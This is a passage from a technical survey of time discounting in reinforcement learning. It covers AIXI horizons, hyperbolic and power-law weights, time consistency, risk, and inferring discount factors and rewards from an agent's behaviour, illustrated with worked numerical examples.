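4. Work out the total reward that each policy would earn up to some horizon, averaged over the weighted programs.
5. Take the first action of the best policy.

No computer can carry out these steps exactly. Even as an ideal, AIXI is incomplete until someone sets the horizon in the fourth step, which Hutter calls the model's only significant arbitrary choice.

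We can't simply remove the horizon. The total reward over an endless future is often infinite, so we often can't use it to rank policies. Letting the horizon grow without limit can also produce an agent that never collects any reward. In an example from Hutter, √l days of unpaid work entitle an agent to l days of holiday, each with a reward of 1. An agent that lives for 110 days earns the most, 100, by working for 10 days and then resting for 100. Repeatedly working for 2 days and resting for 4 would earn only about 73. The longer the agent lives, the longer it should work first, so in the limit it works forever. Maximising average reward doesn't help, because gains and losses over a finite period don't affect it.

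### Horizons that grow with age

An agent with a fixed lifetime keeps to its plans, but designers often don't know how long they will run an agent, since that may depend on how well it does. A fixed lifetime also creates a problem for AIXI, because the lengths of its programs depend on the programming language. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that for any fixed lifetime, some language makes every policy optimal. In that language, each program starts with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions, one bit for each step of its life. All the strings have equal weight, so every sequence of actions does equally well on average. The language is contrived, and the result no longer holds if the agent's lifetime is extended while the language stays the same.

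A moving window needs no fixed lifetime, but it can make an agent abandon its plans. Exponential weights also need no fixed lifetime and avoid this problem, but they fix how far ahead the agent looks. Hutter (2006) points out that for every horizon, some task needs a longer one. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

He recommends weights that fall as a power of the agent's age. With quadratic weights, a reward that arrives when the agent is k steps old has a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)), or roughly 1/k². The weights from age k onwards add up to 1/k, and those from age 2k onwards add up to half as much. By Hutter's definition, which measures how far ahead half the weight lies, the effective horizon therefore equals the agent's age. Here is how it compares with other choices:

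| Weights | Effective horizon at age 10 | at age 100 | at age 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime of 1,000 steps | 496 | 451 | 1 |
| Moving window of 20 steps | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Quadratic, 1/(k(k + 1)) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Near-harmonic, 1/(k ln² k) | about 100 | about 10,000 | about 1,000,000 |

Hutter finds the quadratic choice natural because people aged k years seldom plan more than about k years ahead. In 2003, he preferred weights whose effective horizon grows faster than any computable function. A designer could still make such an agent act impatiently by shrinking its later rewards, the same method that changed a discount factor from 0.8 to 0.75 in the three-offer example.

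The choice of an agent with quadratic weights in the three-offer example depends on its age when the process starts. To make the values comparable, we can rescale the weights so that the present always counts as 1:

| Age at step 0 | Value of the 11 | Value of the 30 | Value of the 80 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 9 | 6.67 | 11 |
| 3 | 11 | 12 | 10.67 | 30 |
| 4 | 11 | 14.29 | 14.55 | 80 |

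Like the other agents whose weights are tied to dates, it seems to grow more patient with age but never abandons a plan.

A growing horizon also affects what an agent learns. Suppose one slot machine pays 0.5 on every pull. With probability 0.15, a second machine pays 1 on every pull, and otherwise it never pays, so one pull is enough to tell which kind it is. An agent with γ = 0.8 never tries the second machine, because the possible gain is too small after discounting. An agent with γ = 0.9 would try it, but for any γ below 1 there is some less promising machine that the agent would never try. An agent with quadratic weights uses the first machine nine times and then tries the second. It planned this switch from the start and learned nothing new in the first nine pulls. Hutter cites results showing that an agent with any fixed γ below 1 can get stuck with the worse machine in this way.

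Growing horizons make other proofs harder. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results from exponential weights to other time-consistent weights only if they fall faster than an exponential series. This excludes power-law weights, which eventually fall more slowly than any exponential series.

### Leaving time preference to the environment

Legg and Hutter wanted a single measure of machine intelligence that didn't require anyone to choose a discount factor. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step with one that averages 0.2 for 80 steps while it explores, and then earns 1 per step. After 100 steps, the totals are about 90 and 36. The second agent catches up after 640 steps. If we discount exponentially, its total is higher only when γ is above about 0.998, so the choice of γ would decide which agent counts as more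 intelligent.

Legg and Hutter observe that discounting does two jobs: it keeps the total finite, and it expresses a preference about timing. They replace it with a rule that no environment may pay out more than 1 in total. An agent's score is then its expected total reward in each environment μ, added up over all computable environments that obey the rule. *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) writes the measure as

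Υ(π) = sum over μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, V is its expected total reward, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments therefore get more weight.

The measure still includes time preference, but expresses it through the rewards. To reproduce the choice of an agent with γ = 0.75 in the three-offer example, the environment would have to offer rewards of 11, 16.88 and 14.24, each divided by a constant such as 20 to stay within the limit. An agent that doesn't discount would then take the second offer. On this approach, the fall in γ from 0.8 to 0.75 is a change in the environment's rewards, and the agent stays the same.

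*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an earlier version of the proposal, raises a difficulty with this. A game can have a limit on its score, but a universe has no rewards for particular agents, because a reward is an interpretation of the state of the world. The paper replies that the limit can belong to a goal system, which interprets the state of the world as rewards. But then the timing preference also belongs to the goal system, so changing that preference again changes the goal.

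The limit also doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists. Take Lattimore and Hutter's stopping example, but let the agent's chance of a single reward of 1 be 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, rising with each step it waits. The total never exceeds 1, so the rule allows this environment. Without discounting, waiting one more step is always better than stopping now, but waiting forever earns nothing. The measure can still score any given agent here, which is all that Legg and Hutter need, but someone building an agent would have to decide when it should stop.

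Later researchers disagree about the proposal. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) follows it and leaves any discounting to the environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which set out to test real programs, objects that we cannot in practice tell whether an arbitrary program respects the limit. It also rejects exponential discounting for long trials, because that gives the least weight to the later steps, when the agent has learned most. Instead, it returns to a fixed lifetime, using undiscounted rewards over trials of fixed length. Lattimore and Hutter find the undiscounted approach elegant and note that it allows more complex preferences about timing, but say that explicit weights let whoever controls the agent directly adjust how short-sighted it is.

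### When discounted and average reward agree

If an agent runs for long enough, its weights might seem not to matter. Hutter proved in 2006 that this is true in a limited sense. Take any series of bounded rewards and any weights that never increase and have a finite sum. Compare two numbers:

- the average reward from the first step to step m, as m grows
- the discounted value of all rewards from step k onwards, divided by the total remaining weight, as k grows.

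If both numbers approach a limit, the limits are equal. But one can approach a limit while the other keeps swinging, as these examples from the paper show:

| Series of rewards | Average reward | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | Approaches 1/2 | Exponential with γ = 0.8: alternates between about 0.56 and 0.44 |
| One 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s, … | Approaches 1/2 | Exponential: swings between almost 0 and almost 1. Quadratic: approaches 1/2 |
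| One 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, … | Swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | Near-harmonic: approaches 1/2 |

In the second series, the runs eventually become much longer than an exponential agent's horizon, so the horizon contains only 1s or only 0s. With quadratic weights, the horizon grows fast enough to cover more and more runs. Hutter proves that if the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, the discounted value has a limit whenever the average does. If it grows at most in proportion to age, the converse holds. Power-law weights satisfy both conditions.

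The agents' objectives can still differ despite this equality. It describes a single series of rewards, and agents with different weights may choose different series. It also concerns only the distant future, so in the three-offer example both limits are zero whichever offer the agent takes.

Naik and colleagues also arrived at average reward, by weighting each state by how often the agent visits it. They note that this works for any discount weights with a finite sum, but not for hyperbolic weights, whose sum is infinite. Algorithm designers also use discounting to approximate average-reward problems. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) does this by solving a discounted problem with γ close to 1, so its discount factor is purely a computational tool.

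### A simulation of a universal agent

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tests different weightings of future rewards in a simulation. To isolate the effect of discounting, it uses AIμ, a version of AIXI that already knows its environment. The agent plans by Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of each action by sampling many possible futures.

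At every step, the agent could take a reward of 4 and return to the start, or advance along a chain that gave no reward until its sixth step, which gave 1,000. Each run lasted 200 steps. The agent searched 10 steps ahead and sampled 10,000 futures, except with power-law weights, where it searched 7 steps ahead and sampled 100,000. Lamont and colleagues counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from the plan made one step earlier. They ignored older plans because the deeper parts of the search were unreliable, so they could have missed some reversals.

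| Weights | Setting | Behaviour | Total reward | Inconsistent actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | γ up to 0.4 | Always took the 4 | 792 | 0 |
| Exponential | γ = 0.5 | Switched erratically | Not given | 0 |
| Exponential | γ of 0.6 or more | Always went for the 1,000 | 33,000 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | κ = 1.8 | Took the 4 and planned to set off next | 792 | 200 |
| Power-law | β = 1.01 | Took the 4 for about 100 steps, then gradually changed to the 1,000 | 15,412 | 0 |

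The experiments used hyperbolic weights with the steepness, κ, between 1 and 3, and produced reversals only at κ = 1.8. At that value, the agent planned at every step to take the reward of 4 now and then go for the reward of 1,000. It procrastinated like this for the whole run and never set off for the larger reward.

The weights printed in the paper don't explain these results. Under the hyperbolic formula, 1/(1 + κt), a larger κ should make the agent less far-sighted, but the paper reports the opposite. Even at κ = 3, the reward of 1,000 is worth about 62 at the start of the chain, while ten rewards of 4 are worth about 7, so the agent should set off at every value tested. The agent with power-law weights should also set off immediately, because at the first step it values the 1,000 at about 164 and ten rewards of 4 at less than 12. Errors in the search or a difference between the formulas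 and the program could be responsible. The experiment illustrates procrastination and growing patience, but it is weak evidence that these weights caused them.

Hyperbolic weights can cause this kind of procrastination. Suppose the large reward is 120 instead of 1,000, the weights are 1/(1 + t), and the agent considers ten steps, including the present one. Setting off at once and then collecting 4s is worth about 21.9, taking one 4 first is worth about 22.5, and taking only 4s is worth about 11.7. The agent therefore takes a 4 and plans to set off at the next step, but the values are the same there, so it delays again.

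### Building hyperbolic values from exponential ones

Deep reinforcement learning usually relies on exponential discounting, because a constant factor lets the agent update its estimate for one state from its estimate for the next. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) shows how to keep this method while discounting hyperbolically. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) describes the idea and proposes a correction.

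The method works because a hyperbolic weight is an average of exponential ones. For k = 1, the average of γ^t over γ from 0 to 1 is 1/(1 + t). An agent can therefore learn the value of each action under several discount factors and average the results. In the three-offer example, averaging 80γ⁶ over the same range gives 80/7 ≈ 11.43, the hyperbolic value of the last offer. Sozou's agent, which doesn't know its hazard rate, performs the same averaging.

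In practice, the agent can use only a limited number of factors. With ten factors from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, the agent would value the 80 at only 7.8 and the 30 at about 8.6, so it would wrongly take the 11. With 100 evenly spaced factors, it would value the 80 at 11.03 and choose correctly. Fedus and colleagues' program uses factors that are closer together near 1, where long delays matter most.

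The more basic problem is their agent's stationary policy, which takes the same action in a given state at every step. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) showed that the best policy for a fixed hyperbolic objective has to depend on time. This is why the resolute agent that chose between 2 and 3 had to keep track of the current step. Under the weights 1/(1 + t), counted from step 0, an agent should prefer $1 to $1.10 one step later if the choice comes at step 0, but should wait if it comes at step 365. A stationary policy makes the same choice both times, so it must get one of them wrong.

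Moghimi and colleagues therefore tell the agent the date and let the discount change with it:

Value at step t = reward + (d(t + 1)/d(t)) × best value at step t + 1

For the weights 1/(1 + t), the factor in brackets is 1/2 at step 0, 2/3 at step 1, 3/4 at step 2 and 10/11 at step 9. An agent that averages over several exponential factors gets the same result by multiplying each factor γ's share of the average by γ^t and rescaling the shares. The higher factors gain influence over time, much as the more patient objective did in Pitis's work-and-play agent.

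At step 2 of the three-offer example, the agent takes the 30 if it uses the original equal shares and waits for the 80 if it uses the adjusted shares.

### What "time-consistent" means here

Moghimi and colleagues call their agent time-consistent and the agent of Fedus and colleagues time-inconsistent. The agent of Moghimi and colleagues keeps maximising the return as weighted from step 0, which makes it resolute in the sense of the previous section. They say their solution assumes "pre-commitment". The agent of Fedus and colleagues restarts the weighting at each step and is close to the naive type. Neither agent is sophisticated. For a sophisticated approach, Moghimi and colleagues point to Bayraktar and colleagues (2024), who treat the agent's present and future selves as players in a game.

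They also call the stationary approach "theoretically incoherent". It is incoherent as a way of maximising the step-0 return, but a designer who wants to model a person giving in to temptation may want an agent that starts afresh at each step. Moghimi and colleagues say that their own agent captures human "preference reversals", meaning that it takes the early $1 but waits for the late $1.10. But it plans both choices at step 0 and keeps to that plan. In Halevy's terms, its preferences are time-consistent but not stationary.

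Their experiment with a simulated investor has a similar limitation. The investor could pay for one goal halfway through a period and a second, twice as valuable, at the end. Over 30 steps, a risk-neutral agent with hyperbolic weights (k = 0.05) achieved the early goal in 44 per cent of runs, compared with 28 per cent for an agent with γ = 0.99. But only the relative weight of steps 15 and 30 matters in this problem, and an exponential agent with γ ≈ 0.976 would weight them in the same ratio. To rule out exponential discounting, we have to compare problems of different lengths. Over 10 steps, the matching factor would be about 0.964, so no single γ fits both lengths.

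In processes that never end, the step-by-step discount of a hyperbolic agent also approaches 1, so the standard proof that the agent's estimates converge doesn't apply, because it requires the discount to stay below some limit under 1. Moghimi and colleagues suggest capping the discount, so that the agent discounts hyperbolically at first and exponentially later. They bound the loss from ignoring risk after the switch to exponential discounting, but they treat the capped weights as the objective, so the bound doesn't include the loss from the cap itself when the agent's real objective is hyperbolic.

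### When discounting interacts with risk

So far, agents have compared policies by expected return. Moghimi and colleagues also consider risk-averse agents, and show in a small example that risk attitude and discounting together determine the choice. An agent on a grid can head for one of six cells, and each pays once and ends the process. Where two payoffs appear below, they are equally likely:

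| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 40 or 0 | 70 or 0 | 40 or 10 | 20 | 70 or 20 | 40 or 30 |
| Step at which it arrives | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |

A risk-averse agent in this example values a gamble with discounted payoff G at

−(1/β) × ln(average of e^(−βG))

The larger β is, the more the worst outcome dominates. Three attitudes to risk and two discount functions produce six different choices:

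| Attitude to risk | Exponential, γ = 0.8 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Cell 2 | Cell 1 |
| Averse, β = 0.5 | Cell 3 | Cell 5 |
| More averse, β = 1.5 | Cell 4 | Cell 6 |

Switching from exponential to hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose an earlier reward and both risk-averse agents choose later ones. The risk-neutral agent is choosing between early gambles, where delay reduces a reward's weight more under hyperbolic discounting. A reward moved from step 1 to step 3 keeps 50 per cent of its weight, compared with 64 per cent under exponential discounting. The risk-averse agents want safer payoffs, which come later, where delay reduces a reward's weight less under hyperbolic discounting. A reward moved from step 7 to step 11 keeps 67 per cent of its weight, compared with 41 per cent under exponential discounting.

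For such an agent, the discount factor can affect the choice between rewards that arrive at the same time. Suppose an agent with β = 0.5 must choose between a certain reward of 10 and a gamble with an even chance of 30 or nothing, both due in ten steps. With γ = 0.8, the certain reward is worth 1.07 and the gamble 1.02, so the agent takes the certain reward. With γ = 0.75, they are worth 0.56 and 0.67, so it gambles. Heavier discounting shrinks the amounts at stake, and this agent cares less about risk when the stakes are small. Changing γ would never change a risk-neutral agent's choice between rewards due at the same time.

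An agent that keeps to its step-0 objective also needs more memory when risk matters. It has to track the reward it has already collected as well as the date, because its willingness to take the next gamble can depend on that total.

### Results on Atari games

Moghimi and colleagues then trained risk-neutral agents on 50 Atari video games, using ten discount factors to approximate hyperbolic weights with k = 0.05. They trained each agent three times per game, for 10 million steps. Their resolute agent compared with the alternatives as follows:

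| Alternative | Does it know the date? | Games in which the resolute agent did better | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fedus and colleagues' hyperbolic method | No | 39 of 50 | 18.1% |
| The same method with the date added | Yes | 33 of 50 | 8.0% |
| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | No | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |
| Ten factors learned, but only the largest used to act | No | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |

The second row is the fairest test of the change in weighting, because both agents have the same information. The improvement there is less than half as large, which suggests that much of the gain in the first row came from knowing the date. The two exponential alternatives didn't know the date either, so their results don't separate the effect of the discount function from the effect of knowing the date.

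A resolute hyperbolic agent's effective horizon also grows with age, as Hutter recommended. With k = 0.05, its step-by-step discount factor rises from about 0.952 at the start of a game to 0.992 after 100 steps and 0.999 after 1,000. The agent that starts afresh applies the same 0.952 to the next step throughout. Planning further ahead late in the game could therefore explain some of the improvement, but probably not all of it, since the agent that acted on the largest factor alone was far-sighted from the start and still did worse in most games.

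## Tell a changed discount from a changed reward by observing behaviour

Suppose an agent in the three-offer example used to wait for the last offer and now takes the second. An observer sees its choices but not its rewards. At least three changes could explain the new choice:

- The agent's discount factor has fallen from 0.8 to 0.75.
- The factor is still 0.8, but the last offer now gives the agent a reward of 70 instead of 80. At step 2, waiting is then worth 70 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 28.7, so the agent takes the 30.
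- The factor and the offers are the same, but the agent has come to dislike waiting, at a cost of 1.5 per step. At step 2, waiting is then worth about 28.3.

Watching the agent make the same choices again doesn't help distinguish a changed discount from a changed reward. Abbring and Daljord (2018) describe the same problem in economics in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that without further assumptions, every discount factor from 0 up to 1 fits the choices equally well, each with its own set of rewards. Economists therefore often assume a plausible value, such as 0.95.

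The problem remains even if the agent's choices show how strongly it prefers one action to another. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider agents that choose better actions more often but sometimes choose worse ones. The observer knows the exact probability of each action in each state. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can still assign any value v to each state, and exactly one reward function will then fit:

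Reward for an action = λ × ln(probability of the action) + v(present state) − γ × expected v(next state)

Here λ measures how random the agent's choices are. The formula works for every γ from 0 up to 1. As with potential shaping, one number per state remains free, even if the observer knows the discount factor.

### When the rewards are known

An observer who knows the rewards can use the agent's policy to narrow the discount factor to one or more intervals. In the three-offer example, an agent that takes the 30 has a discount factor between 0.606 and 0.783, the switching points calculated earlier.

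Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues, at the University of Colorado Boulder, narrowed the range further by changing the environment. They simulated an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and gave it 20 environments in turn, with different rewards and transition probabilities. The agent learned the best policy for each one. The observer knew the rewards and saw the whole policy, calculated which discount factors fitted it, and kept only those that fitted every policy so far. These were the ranges left at the end:

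| States | Actions | Remaining discount factors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.90 to 0.90 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| 50 | 7 | 0.87 to 0.91 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.90 to 0.90 |

An observer who can choose the questions needs fewer of them. For example, the observer can repeat the earlier choice between x now and 1 at the next step, each time setting x to the midpoint of the remaining range of possible discount factors. Ten answers narrow the factor to within 0.001.

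Both methods assume that the agent always acts optimally. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues also show how to find the discount factors for which a policy is only nearly optimal. If we allow the three-offer agent to lose up to 10 per cent of the best possible value, taking the 30 fits any factor from about 0.574 to 0.803. An agent with a factor of 0.8 might then take the 30 by mistake, so the observer could not conclude from this choice that its factor had fallen.

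### Inferring rewards with the wrong discount factor

Inverse reinforcement learning methods usually assume a discount factor and infer rewards that explain the behaviour. Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that if the assumed factor is wrong, these methods can infer rewards with the wrong optimal policies.

Suppose the agent's true factor is 0.75 and its true rewards are 11, 30 and 80, but the method assumes a factor of 0.8. One set of rewards that explains the agent's choices is 11, 26.4 and 54.3, as in the earlier rewriting. Another adds to these offers the −160 and +200 from the earlier shaping example, which cancel at 0.8, so the method has no reason to prefer one set to the other. They lead to different predictions:

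| Rewards | Choice at a factor of 0.75 | Choice at a factor of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 30 | 80 |
| First inferred set | Second offer | Second offer |
| Second inferred set | First offer | Second offer |

Both inferred sets incorrectly predict how a more patient version of the agent would behave, and the second does so even at the agent's true discount factor.

The theorem covers any method whose model of the agent ignores potential shaping, as the three standard models do. One assumes that the agent is optimal, and the other two allow some randomness. A method that uses either of those two can, however, misjudge how random the agent is and still recover the right ranking of policies, provided the rest of its model is correct.

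The 2023 theorem leaves open whether a small error in the discount factor does much harm. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, answer that it can. On the 0-to-1 scale of distance between reward functions described earlier, almost all pairs are about 0.5 apart. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The model of the agent predicts the same behaviour for any two reward functions that differ by potential shaping.
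- In at least one state, the agent's choice of action affects where it goes next.
- The assumed discount factor differs from the true one, by however little.

The method then can't guarantee any bound below 0.5 on the distance between the inferred and true rewards, whichever discount factor we use to measure that distance, so it can't guarantee a result clearly better than picking a reward function at random.

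This is a worst-case result, so a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to make it true. Suppose the true factor is 0.8, the method assumes 0.799, and it considers only rewards attached to the three offers. To explain how much the agent values the last offer, the method would infer a reward of about 80.6 instead of 80, which is a harmless error. The large errors come from reward functions with big additions that nearly cancel. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out such functions might avoid the problem, but the observer must then be sure that the true reward function has not been ruled out too.

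Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging, even with the right discount factor. An agent that slightly prefers one option chooses each option almost as often as an agent that slightly prefers the other, so a small error in the measured frequencies can reverse the inferred ranking. They also cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough to learn both an agent's rewards and its way of acting on them from one set of data.

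### Agents that do not discount exponentially

Even an observer who knows an agent's discount function exactly may be unable to predict what the agent would do with a different one. Skalse and Abate prove two theorems about this in their work on non-exponential discounting. Both cover naive, sophisticated and resolute agents that choose somewhat randomly, in environments where every run ends within a fixed number of steps.

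The first theorem applies whenever the two discount functions differ at any delay that can occur in a process with the given number of states. In that case, there is at least one environment where, for every reward function, another produces the same behaviour under the first discount function but different behaviour under the second. That environment might be unusual, and the theorem doesn't show that the observer's own environment has this problem.

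The second theorem requires the two functions to give different weights to the next step relative to the present, but it applies to *nearly all* environments, meaning those in which the agent's actions affect its chance of reaching at least one state other than the end. The three-offer process is one of these, because the agent can go on to step 1 or stop.

An agent with hyperbolic weights and k = 1 illustrates how the two theorems differ. It gives the next step a weight of 1/2. An exponential agent with a discount factor of 0.8 gives that step a weight of 0.8, so the second theorem applies to this pair. An exponential agent with a factor of 0.5 also gives it 1/2, and the two agents' weights differ only from step 2 onwards (1/3 for the hyperbolic agent and 1/4 for the exponential one at step 2), so only the first theorem applies.

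We can construct a rival set of rewards for the three-offer example by adding +100 when the agent starts to wait and −200 one step later. For the hyperbolic agent, these additions come to 100 − 200/2 = 0, so its behaviour stays the same. With a discount factor of 0.8, they come to 100 − 160 = −60. An agent with that factor would wait for the 80 under the original rewards but take the 11 under the rival ones. So we can't tell from the hyperbolic agent's behaviour here what it would choose if it were consistently patient.

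Skalse and Abate also show that the behaviour of naive and sophisticated agents determines the rewards up to a version of potential shaping, with one free number per state. They leave the resolute case open because a resolute agent's policy can depend on the date.

### Watching the same rewards under different conditions

The observer can learn more by watching agents pursue the same rewards with different discount factors or in different environments. The −160 and +200 cancelled at a factor of 0.8 but not at 0.75, so an observer who saw an agent with each factor could detect them. Cao and colleagues prove that observing two agents with the same reward function and different known discount factors can be enough to determine the rewards, except for a constant added to all of them. Observing one agent in two environments can also be enough.

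Their theorem requires the agents' actions to have sufficiently varied effects. The three-offer process fails this condition because the agent has no choices between steps 2 and 6. Suppose we add +600 for waiting at step 2, −1,550 at step 3 and +1,000 at step 4. Counted from step 2, the additions come to

600 − 1,550γ + 1,000γ²

This is zero at both 0.75 and 0.8, so watching agents with these factors wouldn't reveal the additions. But the additions would make an agent with a factor of 0.5 wait for the 80 instead of taking the 11. If the agents could also stop at step 3, the observer would see them stop there to avoid the −1,550.

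Even when the condition holds, the two discount factors shouldn't be too close together. The observer estimates the probabilities from a limited number of choices, and similar discount factors can make the results very sensitive to errors in these estimates.

An observer can also infer rewards from a single agent with a known deadline. As the deadline approaches, the agent plans over fewer steps while the rewards stay the same, so its behaviour can change. Cao and colleagues show that these changes can determine the rewards up to a constant if the observer knows the agent's discount factor and the reward at the deadline. For example, this works in a deterministic process if the agent can stay in its starting state and has at least one step more than it needs to reach any other state.

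An observer who can design the environments doesn't have to rely on such chance differences. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives a procedure for choosing environments to recover the reward function as fully as theoretically possible. The number of environments needed grows only logarithmically.

If the discount factors are unknown, the observer can try different combinations and see which ones let a single shared reward function explain every agent's behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tests this by trying factors in steps of 0.01. In the environments designed for the study, only the true factors fitted. But in a toy environment with two agents, every pair of factors fitted, each with its own reward function, and about 40 per cent of these reward functions gave large errors in new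 tasks. So observing two agents with different discount factors isn't always enough to identify those factors, even when the fit is good.

### Exclusion restrictions

Economists usually can't choose the environment, so they look for situations that already separate present from future rewards. They rely on an exclusion restriction, an assumption that some circumstance affects a person's future prospects but not the immediate reward from a choice.

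Abbring and Daljord describe a study of petrol buyers who collect points towards a prize. Filling the tank is presumably worth the same today whether a driver has few points or many, but a driver close to the prize has more to gain from the next few points. If drivers buy more often as they get closer, this shows they care about the future.

American prescription-drug insurance is another example. Patients in the data paid 25 per cent of the cost while their total spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and the full cost between $2,510 and $5,726. A patient who looked ahead and was close to $2,510 late in the year would cut back before reaching it, while one who ignored the future would cut back only after passing it.

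The size of the response gives an estimate of the discount factor. Under the assumption that Magnac and Thesmar use, the calculation is a simple division:

Change in the log-odds of the choice = discount factor × change in expected future value

In a numerical example from Abbring and Daljord, the log-odds change by 0.0400 and the future value by 0.1291, so the discount factor is their ratio, 0.31. However, the assumption is hard to check or justify in practice because it concerns the combined value of two particular sequences of choices.

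Abbring and Daljord instead assume that the immediate reward is the same in two situations, as in the petrol example. This assumption is easier to defend, but more than one discount factor may fit the data, because the change in future value now depends on the discount factor. In their example, factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit, since the person could care little about a large change in prospects or a lot about a small one. Abbring and Daljord prove that only finitely many factors can fit, apart from those very close to 1, as long as the person's choices differ between the two situations or a condition on their future prospects holds. In some simple problems, such as deciding when to stop, only one factor fits.

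Sometimes no discount factor fits the data under an exclusion restriction, so researchers can partly check that assumption. They also need to know how the random part of people's choices is distributed, because if they allow almost any distribution, every discount factor fits again.

The common model of present bias has two discount factors. One reduces the weight of everything after the present, and the other reduces it further with each step. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that finding both factors requires at least two restrictions.

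### A test in which the size of the reward cancels

An experimenter can create an exclusion restriction by offering the same prize at different dates. Suppose an agent can have a prize now, or the same prize at step 2 and again at step 4. If the prize gives a reward of r, waiting is better when

γ²r + γ⁴r > r

The r cancels, so the experimenter doesn't need to know it. The switching point is a discount factor of about 0.786. An agent with a factor of 0.75 takes the prize now, because it values the later prizes together at only 0.88 times an immediate one. An agent with a factor of 0.8 waits, because it values them at 1.05 times an immediate one.

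This test can distinguish between the explanations at the start of this section. A cost of waiting could still mislead the experimenter, so it is best to repeat the test with a much larger prize:

| Explanation for taking the 30 | Prize with a reward of 30 | Prize with a reward of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor fell to 0.75 | Now | Now |
| Last offer fell to 70, factor still 0.8 | Wait | Wait |
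| Waiting costs 1.5 per step, factor still 0.8 | Now | Wait |

In the third row, the penalty for waiting totals about 4.4 after discounting. This is more than the agent gains by waiting for the smaller prizes, but less than it gains by waiting for the larger ones. Impatience reduces the value of large and small prizes in the same proportion, so impatience alone would lead to the same choice for both.

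An experimenter can measure the whole discount function by offering the agent a choice between a chance p of getting a prize now and the same prize for certain at step t. The agent is indifferent when p equals the weight it gives to step t. An agent with a discount factor of 0.8 would switch from one option to the other at 80 per cent for a delay of one step, 64 per cent for two and 26 per cent for six. A hyperbolic agent with k = 1 would switch at 50, 33 and 14 per cent for the same delays.

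This version also depends on the agent's attitude to risk. The risk-averse agent described earlier, with β = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.8, would switch at 84 per cent for a one-step delay if the prize were worth 1, and at 99 per cent if it were worth 10. If the switching point changes with the size of the prize, it doesn't measure discounting alone.

Both versions assume that a prize gives the same reward whenever it arrives, and the first version also assumes that a second prize is worth as much as the first. If the prize is money, the assumption about timing can fail for someone who is short of cash, as some of Halevy's students may have been. The agent also has to trust that the prize will come. If it expects the process to end early, it will answer like an impatient agent unless the experimenter convinces it that the process will last.

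No test of this kind can distinguish a lower discount factor from rewards that shrink with the date, like the rewritten offers of 26.4 and 54.3. To tell them apart, the experimenter would need evidence other than the agent's choices, such as the agent's program.

### Helpers that misjudge a person's discounting

A wrong discount function doesn't always lead to bad decisions. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) simulates AI helpers that encourage a person to pursue a distant goal, such as recovering through physical therapy. The person discounts hyperbolically and may settle for a smaller, nearer reward. At each step, the helper can either make the person more patient for that step or do nothing.

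The helper knows the rewards but may have the wrong discount function, so it can fail to intervene when the person needs help, or intervene when the person would have reached the goal anyway. Moore and colleagues considered failing to intervene the worse error and looked for an exponential discount factor that would rule it out.

Suppose the nearer reward is m steps away and the goal is Δ steps further. The hyperbolic person settles for the nearer reward if it is at least (1 + km)/(1 + k(m + Δ)) times as large as the goal's reward. A person with a constant factor γ would settle for it if it were at least γ^Δ times as large. If γ^Δ is never greater than the first ratio, the helper will expect the person to give in whenever the person really would. The strictest case is m = 0 and Δ = 1, which gives

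γ = 1/(1 + k)

This factor is the weight that the person gives to the next step. Moore and colleagues prove that a helper using it never misses a necessary intervention if the helper also assumes that intervening makes the person completely patient. The proof covers deterministic environments with no rewards along the way.

A smaller factor would also be safe, but it would cause more unnecessary interventions. An established alternative, γ = e^(−k), is based on the average hazard rate and gives about 0.37 instead of 0.5 for k = 1. Suppose the person can have 0.45 now or reach a goal worth 1 at the next step. The person values the goal at 0.5 and keeps going. A helper using 0.5 predicts this, but one using 0.37 intervenes unnecessarily.

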